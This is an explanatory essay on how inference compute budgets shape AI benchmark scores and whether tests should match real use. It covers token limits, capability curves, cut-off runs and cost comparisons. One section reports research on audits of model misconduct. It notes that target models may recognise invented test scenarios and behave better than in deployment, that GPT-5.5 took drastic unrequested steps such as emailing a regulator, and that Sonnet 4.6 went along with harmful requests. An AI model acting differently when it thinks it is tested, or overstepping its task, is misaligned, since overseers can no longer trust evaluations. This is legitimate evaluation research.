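# Should AI benchmarks be run with the compute a model will actually use?

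## How a compute budget changes a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to find out what a model can do, and they usually report one number, such as the percentage of tasks solved. That number depends on the model and on how much work the evaluators let it do on each task before they stop it. The computation a trained model uses while working on a task is called inference compute, or test-time compute, and is separate from the computation used to train it. With ten times as much inference compute, the same model may score much higher, slightly higher or no higher, depending on the benchmark.

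Somebody has to choose a compute budget, and no choice is neutral. The score can understate what the model is able to do if the budget is tight, or reflect results that no ordinary user would pay for if it is generous.

### Tokens, reasoning and runs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. Every token takes computation to process, so evaluators use token counts as a rough measure of inference compute. The measure is rough because a large model does more computation per token than a small one.

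Many current models write at length before they answer. In this hidden text, which consists of reasoning tokens, the model breaks the problem into parts, tries an approach, checks a step, and may start again. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI charges for them as output even though the user never sees them, so a one-line answer can be expensive.

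An agent is a model that can also act, for instance by running commands on a computer. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes its requests to the tools, returns the results, manages its memory and decides when it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, describes the resulting loop of reasoning and tool calls, which changes the state of the environment as it goes. One attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the final answer or the end of the budget, is a run. (Anthropic's word is "trial", and many papers use "trajectory".)

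Agent runs use up tokens much faster than the length of their output suggests, because the scaffold normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. By step 100 the conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens in total, since it has read the earliest steps a hundred times over. This is why budgets for agents run into the millions. (Providers often charge less for text that the model has already read, so the bill grows more slowly than the count.)

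### The settings that fix the budget

The most direct control is the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. Token budgets can be confusing because evaluators count different tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes evaluation software called Inspect. The manual page *Setting Limits* explains that a token limit can cover all tokens, only the tokens the model writes, or a weighted mix, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. In the 100-step run above, a limit of 1 million on all tokens would end the run after about 31 steps, but the run would never reach the same limit on output alone.

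Reasoning effort is a setting, such as low, medium or high, that influences how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's scale goes from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every level. The models also adjust on their own, using fewer tokens on simple tasks. Because the effort setting doesn't cap the length of a response, a developer who wants a hard limit sets one separately. A model can use all the tokens under that limit for reasoning and return no visible answer. OpenAI advises people who are starting out to leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. An evaluator who sets the limit far below that may end up grading empty responses.

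Evaluators can also limit the number of turns (calls to the model), the number of messages, the money spent, or the time. If the limit is on clock time, a busy server can lower a model's score, so Inspect also offers a limit on working time, which leaves out most of the waiting.

These units do not convert neatly into one another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) converts published limits to tokens by checking how many tokens its own runs had used when each limit would have stopped them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, published evaluations allow between 50 and 250 turns, which the paper puts at roughly 473,000 to 16 million tokens. The highest limit therefore allows five times as many turns as the lowest but more than thirty times as many tokens. Rereading earlier steps probably accounts for much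 of the difference.

Often nobody reported a limit, so there is none to convert. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied, including papers, developers' model documentation and leaderboards. They found no stated token budget in 69%, no time limit in 77% and no turn cap in 93%.

The number of attempts can also affect the score. Evaluators may let a model submit several answers within one run, and they may give it several separate runs at the same task. If the model can resubmit, evaluators also choose whether to provide correctness feedback, which tells the model during the run whether its submitted answer is right. Some real work provides this feedback, as when a program passes or fails its tests, but a lot of real work does not.

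The last setting is what the scaffold does when a long run fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The scaffold can compact the history. AISI's *Compaction* lists the usual methods, which are to replace the earlier conversation with a summary written by a model, delete old tool results, or drop the oldest messages. Inspect compacts by default at 90% of the window. McFadyen and colleagues compacted at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. Without compaction, a run normally has to end when the window is full, however much of the token budget is left. Compaction lets the run continue, but the summary may omit something the model needs later.

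Choosing these settings well, along with the prompts and tools, is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

### One long run or several short ones

Evaluators with 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million each. One long run (serial compute) gives the model room to explore, notice a mistake and repair it, while several shorter runs (parallel compute) give it fresh starts. If a task takes 3 million tokens to complete, none of the ten short runs will finish it. But if the hard part is finding the right idea, ten fresh starts may do better than one long run that began badly.

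When a model attempts a task several times in parallel, its score depends on how the attempts are counted. A common measure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, written pass@3 for three attempts. It suits cases where someone can recognise the right answer, for example by running a test. A customer who needs the agent to work every time cares about the chance that all the attempts succeed, and the gap between the two figures grows quickly with the number of attempts. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times out of three and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three.

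When nobody can recognise the right answer, a rule has to select one, such as a vote among the attempts or a score from another model, and the benchmark then partly measures that rule. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to spend compute, in which several unfinished attempts are scored as they develop and the weak ones are dropped. The paper argues that results become hard to compare when researchers group all these methods under a single "budget", and that a benchmark tests the whole system of model, prompt, selection rule and stopping rule.

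### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute it was allowed to spend. McFadyen and colleagues build it from individual runs. Let $s_i$ be the final score of run $i$ (for a pass-or-fail task, 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise), and let $k_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for the run is a single step:

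$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < k_i \\ s_i & \text{if } t \ge k_i \end{cases}$$

The curve for the benchmark is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

In an invented example, a model gets one run at each of a benchmark's 100 tasks. It solves 40 tasks within 100,000 tokens, 15 more within 1 million, and 10 more within 10 million. Its score is therefore 40%, 55% or 65%, depending on which of these token limits is used.

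| Token budget per task | Tasks solved | Score | Tasks not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 40 | 40% | 60 |
| 1 million | 55 | 55% | 45 |
| 10 million | 65 | 65% | 35 |

The model is the same in every row. Both scores are calculated correctly, but readers who see only the 40% will have a quite different idea of the model from readers who see only the 65%.

The evaluator can fill in this table by running every task once with the 10-million cap, recording when each success came, and calculating the scores for the smaller budgets afterwards. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tools that find faults in software, does this with time. It reports scores at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes from the same runs, giving credit only to runs that had finished by each cut-off. This assumes that a run under a smaller cap would have gone the same way up to that cap, which is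 reasonable when the model isn't told its budget. A model told it has a small budget might skip its checks and answer sooner.

The horizontal axis can show resources other than tokens. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, treats ability as score as a function of resources used, usually measured in money, and notes that time or tokens would also work.

A curve built with the formula above never falls, because each run keeps its best score so far. In real use, a model without feedback may write down the right answer, keep working, and replace it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission of such runs, solve rates dropped on most of their benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. Hariri and colleagues define the curve more generally, as the expected score of the answer the system finally returns at each budget. Under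 that definition, more compute can lower the score. This can happen when a flawed selection rule chooses among more candidates, because more of them are wrong answers that look right.

A capability curve reaches its plateau when more compute adds almost nothing. By convention, McFadyen and colleagues convert the gain over the last doubling of the budget into a rate per tenfold increase, and call growth weak if that rate is below 1 percentage point. If the invented model had solved 62 tasks by 5 million tokens, its last doubling would have added 3 points, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so its curve would still be climbing. In such a case, AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the reported score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

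### What a cut-off run shows

At a budget of 0.1 million tokens, the invented model fails 60 tasks. With 10 million tokens, it would solve 25 of those and still fail the other 35. Someone who has only the results at 0.1 million cannot tell which of the failed tasks the model would solve with more tokens.

Statisticians call an observation of this kind censored. The standard example is a medical study that closes while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that these patients survived at least until the closing date. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. If $T$ is the step at which a run would first succeed and $C$ is the step at which the evaluator stops it, the evaluator observes only the smaller of the two. A run that reaches $C$ without success shows only that the model had not solved the task by then, and it might have solved it with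 more steps. Benchmark scores don't distinguish tasks the model had not yet solved from tasks it could not solve, because runs that hit a limit still receive a grade, which according to AISI is nearly always "incorrect".

Treating every cut-off run as a success that needed more time would be just as wrong. Patients all die eventually, but an agent may never solve its task, so $T$ can be infinite. AISI points out that extra steps sometimes only prolong a run in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem that it cannot solve with any amount of compute. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an apparent case from an international joint testing exercise. Although one anonymised model, Model E, hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the budget did not appear to be the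 main constraint when the testers calculated its success rate at a range of simulated budgets. They suggested that Model E was using its tokens without making progress.

Many failed runs end before they use up their budget, so a larger budget alone would not change their results. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run early if the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. In their runs without correctness feedback, that rule ended more than 90% of runs on four of five benchmarks, and the token budget ended at most 8%. On the fifth, Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks at a computer's command line, about a third of runs used up their tokens.

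### How the question arose

The choice of budget became hard to ignore in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length. Its accuracy rose steadily the longer it reasoned. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the majority answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. These differences came entirely from compute spent after training.

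There are four main views on which budget evaluators should use:

- Match real use, so that the model gets the compute it will have in its users' hands.
- Report scores across a range of budgets, and publish the curve instead of a point on it.
- Compare models at equal cost, since a token from one model may cost many times as much as a token from another.
- Accept a cheaper substitute, because large budgets are expensive and a shorter or smaller test may predict the result well enough.

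People disagree partly because they use tests for different purposes. A company choosing a product wants to know what it will get for the price it plans to pay. Anyone ranking models needs conditions that are fair to all of them, and anyone tracking progress needs conditions that stay comparable across generations of models. People judging whether a model is dangerous have to consider what a determined, well-funded user could do with it. McFadyen and colleagues add that results at low compute budgets also matter for judging danger, since they indicate what people with few resources could do.

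## The case for testing models as they will be used

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to give its staff an AI model that scored 90% on a benchmark of medical questions. If the evaluators let the model reason for ten minutes about each question, but the hospital's software will allow it only ten seconds, the hospital can conclude little from the 90%.

People who want test budgets to match real use generalise from cases like this one. They treat a score as evidence of what will happen when people use the model, so they want to test it under similar conditions. External validity is how well a test result holds in real use. Evaluators already consider it when they choose tasks and prompts, and these proponents think they should also consider it when they choose the compute budget.

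Testing models as they will be used can mean raising the compute limit as well as lowering it. A programmer who leaves an agent working overnight may use far more tokens than most benchmarks allow, so a faithful test of that use would need a higher limit.

### What the official guidance recommends

The idea has official backing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* gives three principles for designing a test:

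- **Comparability:** the test should allow meaningful comparisons across models, versions or dates. The Network wants evaluators always to grade answers in the same way. It is more flexible about how models produce the answers, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.
- **External validity:** the test should reflect the conditions of use "as far as is practical". For a customer-service product, that means prompts, conversations and tasks like those of real customers.
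- **Cost control:** evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost, for instance when they choose the number of test items and repeated trials. The Network leaves open whether versions of a test that use less compute count as good practice.

The Network does not rank these principles, and they can conflict. Setting the same token limit for every model makes the results easier to compare, but that limit may not match how anyone uses any of the models. The Network advises evaluators to report the reasoning effort setting and to choose it to fit the purpose of the evaluation. If the purpose is to measure typical performance, they should make sure that the observed performance matches what the model would show in practice. The guidance does not cover agents in any depth, although budgets vary most for agents.

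The Network drew on NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that does cover agents. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments by the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's design principles as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. It also quotes the draft's observation that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". NIST therefore allows for tests that deliberately differ from typical use.

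The draft also treats reasoning effort as a matter of cost control because, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, higher effort can "inflate performance". But a high-effort score is accurate for someone who will run the model at high effort, and inflated only for those who will run it at low effort.

The Network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity. Readers can judge whether a budget resembles their own use only if the evaluators publish it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends that every benchmark result state the generation budget and what made the model stop. Published results often omit other details as well as the token limit. Of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 46% did not state how many answers a model could submit in a run, and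 56% did not state how many runs it had at each task.

### What ordinary use looks like

To match real use, evaluators need to know how much compute models use in practice, but few public figures exist. The companies that serve the models have the logs. Outsiders have to estimate usage from default settings, prices and the cost of test runs.

Defaults matter because many users never change them. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, recorded the default reasoning effort that several models used in July 2026 when developers called them from their own software. It was medium for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models and high for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The "high" setting worked differently across the three Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.8 did no separate thinking unless the developer asked for it, Sonnet 5 adjusted how much thinking it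 did, and Fable 5 always had thinking on. An evaluator who reports only "default settings" therefore tells readers very little about how the model was run.

Figures on how many people use heavier settings are harder to find. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that 24% of the company's Plus subscribers were using reasoning models on a given day, up from 7% before the release of GPT-5. Among free users the share had risen from under 1% to 7%. These numbers are more than a year old and don't separate high effort from low, but they show how quickly habits can change when a company changes its product.

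The cost per answer varies widely between models at their default settings. When Moon gave models the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME mathematics exam, GPT-5.6 Terra cost an average of about 2 cents per problem and Claude Fable 5 about 22 cents. Fable's most expensive answer cost $1.99, about 19 times the model's median.

Agents use more compute. On the general tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, an average run used 114,000 tokens and cost $0.63 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 237,000 tokens and $0.07 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Because these are benchmark runs, they indicate what an everyday task might cost but don't show how people divide their spending.

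The software around the model, called the scaffold, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured the cost of agents that answer questions about data. With GPT-5.5, the average task cost $0.34 in the basic setup. Adding memory compaction led the agent to check its work repeatedly, which raised the cost to $2.67. Having several agents work together as well raised it to $5.27. For Google's Gemini, adding a semantic layer (a set of definitions that explains the data to the agent) cut the cost from $0.39 to $0.19. An evaluator who copies a customer's effort setting but not the customer's scaffold could easily misestimate the cost by a factor of ten.

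### Why list prices and averages mislead

Working out how many tokens a typical customer could afford at a model's list price is an unreliable way to estimate how much compute the model will use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models in pairs on 12 sets of tasks. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

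The main reason is that some models use many more thinking tokens than others. In an example from the first version of the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved a probability problem about a lottery by much the same method. GPT-5.2 used roughly 500 thinking tokens and Gemini more than 11,000, which made Gemini's answer about 2.5 times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues excluded thinking tokens from the costs in that version, 70% of the reversals disappeared. In the later version, which added agent tasks, the number of turns was another major cause.

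The researchers chose settings to bring out each model's full reasoning ability, so their figures don't describe the average customer. In the first version, they ran GPT-5.2 at high effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking. The most extreme reversal, a 28-fold gap, was between Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, whose thinking was always on. Someone using other settings would see different reversals. Customers therefore have a reason to measure spending on their own kind of work, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

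Costs also vary when the same model repeats the same problem. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems, with identical prompts. On average, the longest run on a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, with GPT-5 Mini. Moon found that Claude Sonnet 5's five attempts at one problem, at explicit high effort, included wrong answers that cost less than a tenth of a cent and one correct answer that cost 39 cents.

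An evaluator should not cap a test at the average number of tokens used in practice. Suppose half of a company's runs on some task take 1 million tokens and the other half take 3 million. A test capped at the average, 2 million, would fail all the longer runs, although the company would have let them finish. To reproduce real use, the evaluator has to stop runs by the same rule users do, which for many users means waiting until the model is done.

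Success varies between runs too. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that an agent often succeeded at a task once and failed it the next time under the same conditions. They want evaluators to repeat each task (they used five runs) and report how consistent the results are. They also distinguish agents that a person supervises from agents that work alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough with supervision but not without it.

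### Scores above and below what users get

The best-known mismatch involves OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, reported its results. The preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each, which kept it within the benchmark's spending limit, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each and about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize tested o3 again when OpenAI released it in April 2025, and the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

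OpenAI announced that o3 had scored above 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch later tested the released model and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more compute, and noted that the two tests used different versions of the problem set.

The gap may reflect changes to the model as well as the change in compute. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, adjusted for use in products. The December scores may well have been correct for the system that produced them, but customers could not buy that system, and many people took the scores as a forecast of what they would get.

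Test budgets can also fall short of real use. According to McFadyen and colleagues, FrontierMath's evaluators once used a scaffold limited to 100,000 tokens and later raised the limit tenfold. Opus 4.6 used more than 100,000 tokens on the average general task in *Claw-Eval*, and a mathematician with a research-level problem would probably not stop sooner than someone with an office task.

The same effort setting can be too generous for one model and too strict for another. *ReGE* (2026), a study of agents that learn from experience, ran several OpenAI models at medium effort because that was their default, but medium would have been below the default for Sonnet 5. A test that gives a model as many tokens as users do may still be more generous in other ways, such as telling the model whether its answer was right.

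### Realism can cost more compute

So far, matching real use has meant adjusting how much compute the tested model is allowed to use. In tests of behaviour, the evaluator may have to use more compute on the test environment.

Developers use automated audits to look for misconduct in models. An auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the computer, while the target model responds. But the target may notice that the scenario is invented and behave better than it would in real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) tested two remedies.

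The first remedy, critique refinement, uses extra compute on every move the auditor makes. In the main version, the auditor drafts four possible actions. In each of two rounds, a copy of the target model criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. A copy of the target then picks the most lifelike result. The other remedy, DISH, places the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those of a real deployment.

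To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the target one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which looked more real. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose ordinary audits in 10% of pairs, and critique refinement raised this rate to 26%. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 1% to 6%. In a separate set of coding scenarios, DISH raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Using both remedies worked better than using either alone.

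The gains were real, but most of the gap remained. They may also make critique refinement look more effective than it is, because copies of the same model helped write the audits, selected the best versions and then judged the results.

Critique refinement was expensive. Ahlqvist and colleagues had to extend an ordinary audit from a maximum of 30 turns to 235 to make it cost about as much. The longer audits, which could go back and try different approaches, turned up more worrying behaviour, but even their most realistic branches were less convincing than the refined audits (18% against 28% for Sonnet 4.6). An evaluator who wants to find as many problems as possible should probably buy more attempts. Realism is worth paying for if the evaluator suspects that the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

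Making the audits more realistic also changed models' scores for worrying behaviour. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The more realistic scenarios did not set up the situation that provoked these steps, and its score fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it more often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work.

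### Which use, and at whose prices?

The main objection to testing models as they will be used is that a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model may use a few hundred tokens to answer a student's question and millions to work on a company's code. Any one budget that evaluators choose as realistic will represent only one group of users. Some of the people who matter most for safety, such as well-funded attackers, are not typical users.

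Use also changes as prices fall. In 2023 GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By early 2026, as Chen and colleagues note, the much stronger GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14. *ReGE* lists a smaller drop, with GPT-6 Luna costing half as much per input token as GPT-5.6 Luna and less than half as much per output token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much as other models to about half as much within two quarters, largely because of competition from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. When tokens become this much cheaper, people can afford to let models work for longer, so a test budget that matched real use in January may be well below it by December.

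An alternative is to report the score at the plateau of the capability curve, regardless of how much users will spend. *metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from METR, describes this as roughly the score at the highest reasonable level of spending, and notes that it is not well defined if the curve never levels off. Like the preview scores for o3, a plateau score also doesn't show how well the model will perform for a customer who spends a tenth as much.

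Defenders of realistic budgets have a better reply, which is to say whose use the test represents and to weight the budgets accordingly. If $S(b)$ is the model's score with budget $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of a customer's tasks that get that budget, the score for that customer is:

$$S_{\text{use}} = \sum_b w_b\, S(b)$$

Suppose two customers use the invented model from the previous section. A help desk gives it little compute for most tasks, and a software firm often lets it work for longer.

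| Token budget per task | Model's score | Help desk's tasks | Software firm's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| 1 million | 55% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 million | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| **Weighted score** | | **45%** | **57.5%** |

Each weighted score is realistic for its own customer. If prices fall and the help desk moves to a mix of 40%, 40% and 20%, its weighted score rises to 51%, and nobody has to run the benchmark again.

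People probably use more compute on harder tasks, but the formula assumes that tasks with large budgets are no harder than the rest. A careful evaluator would group the tasks by difficulty and weight each group separately. The weights would have to come from usage logs or from a customer who knows its own workload.

I think this reply works well for a specific product, where the developer knows the default settings and can check how long real runs last. For a general model, the weights are much more of a guess, and an average can hide the rare high-compute uses that somebody may care about most. Accepting the reply also means giving up the idea of one realistic budget, since a weighted score requires measuring the model at several budgets.

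## The case for reporting scores across a range of budgets

If evaluators have to measure a model at several budgets to calculate a weighted score, they could publish all the measurements. Supporters of this approach think that no single budget is right and that the capability curve is the real result of the test. Customers and regulators can then look at the part of the curve that concerns them.

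### Brown's argument

The best-known advocate is Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who built poker programs before working on language models. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that a single benchmark number obscures trends in what models can do. Poker and Go programs became much stronger when they could search ahead during play, and he thinks reasoning models have brought the same effect to language. He made the case in June 2026 and in talks at Stanford and at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

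His argument starts from the fact that benchmark scores depend on compute. In an interview The Transcript Desk published as *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he said that reporting one number per benchmark made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3 but was already doubtful for GPT-4. He thinks it was clearly wrong once models could reason at length.

Brown also argues that evaluators often can't avoid the problem by giving each model enough compute to reach its plateau, because the plateau is too far away. According to the slides for his Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks. Few evaluators can run hundreds of tasks for that long, and they don't know in advance where scores will level off.

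The gains from some methods level off early. Taking the most common answer among many attempts raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts. Longer reasoning and checking can keep improving scores after that method stops helping.

A published score is often only a lower bound on what the model can do. It also doesn't show the model's efficiency, since a model that needs 1 million tokens to reach 60% gets the same entry in the table as one that needs 10 million.

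### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4

Brown's example is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.4 in a large table of single scores, all at the "xhigh" effort setting. On several benchmarks the new model looks only slightly better. It scored 58.6% against 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, and 81.8% against 79.0% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. (The gap was not small everywhere. On Terminal-Bench it was more than 7 points.)

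The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 looks larger when we account for token use. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) gives figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models on a standard set of benchmarks and combines the results into an index. GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the index with about 75 million tokens, and GPT-5.4 scored 57 with about 120 million. GPT-5.4 would presumably have scored below 57 if limited to 75 million tokens, so the gap at equal token use should be more than 3 points. How much more depends on how GPT-5.4's score changes with its token budget, which we can't tell from a single score.

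The comparison changes again if the measure is money. GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI doubled the price per token, so the total cost was about 20% higher ($0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$). A buyer with a fixed sum to spend would therefore see a smaller improvement than a researcher counting tokens. But OpenAI reports that an outside testing firm, Irregular, paid less per success with GPT-5.5 on its hacking challenges.

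Extra compute can also make results worse. On a benchmark that tests whether models object to plausible-sounding questions that make no sense, GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute, objected to about 35%.

### Tokens, dollars or elapsed time

The horizontal axis of the curve can show tokens, dollars or elapsed time, and each of them distorts the comparison in its own way.

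Tokens are easy to count, and the count stays the same when a company changes its prices. But an axis of tokens treats a token from a small, cheap model as equal to one from a large, expensive model. The Brooks Review's *LLM vIPD* (2026), a blogger's analysis of Artificial Analysis data, shows how much this matters:

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost of those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
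| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | 78,000 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 26,000 | $0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 37,000 | $0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 32,000 | $1.61 |

DeepSeek's model used the most tokens of the four and was still the cheapest by a factor of about 35. These figures are rough because the blogger inferred most of the token counts from totals and left out the cost of input. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, with all costs included, put Sol at $1.04 per task and Fable 5 at $2.75.

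Dollars measure what the buyer pays and can be compared with human wages. METR adds that the total should include costs beyond the model's tokens, such as those of any experiments an agent runs. But dollar figures go out of date. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The same tokens can also have several prices on the same day. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it charged half the standard rate for batch work and 2.5 times that rate for priority service, a fivefold difference.

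Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it can be a poor measure of how much compute the system used. Ten copies of a model running in parallel for an hour use about ten times as many tokens as one copy running for an hour. Brown notes that such parallel methods save time but use compute less efficiently than a single chain of reasoning. Time also depends on how fast the provider runs the model. OpenAI sold a fast mode for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool that produced tokens 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the cost, which would shift the model's curve left when plotted against time and right when plotted against dollars.

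In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Brown's Stanford lecture, Shurui Liu recommends reporting performance against both compute and time. If an evaluator records the number of tokens of each type and the elapsed time, readers can calculate the dollar cost at current prices.

Readers also need to look at the scale. Most published curves use a logarithmic axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the compute by ten, and on that axis many curves look like straight lines:

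$$S(x) = a + b \log_{10} x$$

Here $x$ is the compute and $b$ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. If $b$ is 10, gaining 10 points takes ten times as much compute, and gaining 20 takes a hundred times as much. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about OpenAI's o1 results and similar ones. A line can seem to show steady progress while the compute required grows exponentially, and it must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%.

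### A fixed budget, announced in advance

Brown also suggests that evaluators who want a single number could fix a budget and tell the model what it is. Human exams work this way. Candidates know they have three hours and plan their time accordingly, and people generally accept the results even though the candidates might have done better with more time.

The announcement matters because an agent with a day to work should plan differently from one with a week. A log from PostTrainBench, a benchmark described below, shows an agent adjusting its plan to the time left. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train a small model to write computer programs, and it could check a timer. It began with about 200,000 training examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours, and the job timed out. With just under four hours left, it cut the set to 20,000 examples and finished training.

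METR thinks that agents and humans should ideally both know their budget and how they will be scored, but says that nobody knows how large an effect this has. When the budget is announced, evaluators can no longer calculate the scores for smaller budgets from one long run. They have to repeat the test at each budget, so plotting scores across budgets takes more compute.

### "Adequate labor"

Joel Becker and a co-author at METR also use human work as the standard of comparison in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026). They argue that many benchmarks don't give models "adequate labor". A model has adequate labor if it can spend tokens until its performance plateaus or, for people who care about cost, until it has cost more than a human would for the same task. The cost-based definition is more practical because it gives evaluators a place to stop even when performance keeps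 improving.

Their best evidence comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The METR researchers expected scores to level off as they allowed more attempts, but they kept rising. Becker and his co-author acknowledge that the score from a single long attempt usually levels off. The gains came from making many attempts and keeping the best, which works on RE-Bench because agents can see their scores as they go.

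On PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on a single high-end chip to improve the score of a small language model on one benchmark. The model starts with only its basic training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reported 23.2% for the best agent and 51.1% for versions of the same models that their developers had trained further. The developers' further training had taken thousands of chip-hours and was meant to make the models good at many things, while each agent had to improve only one score.

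A longer limit might not have helped much by itself. Some of the agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Those agents needed a prompt or scaffold that kept them working. Scores have also risen under the same limit. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) kept the ten-hour limit and lists 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

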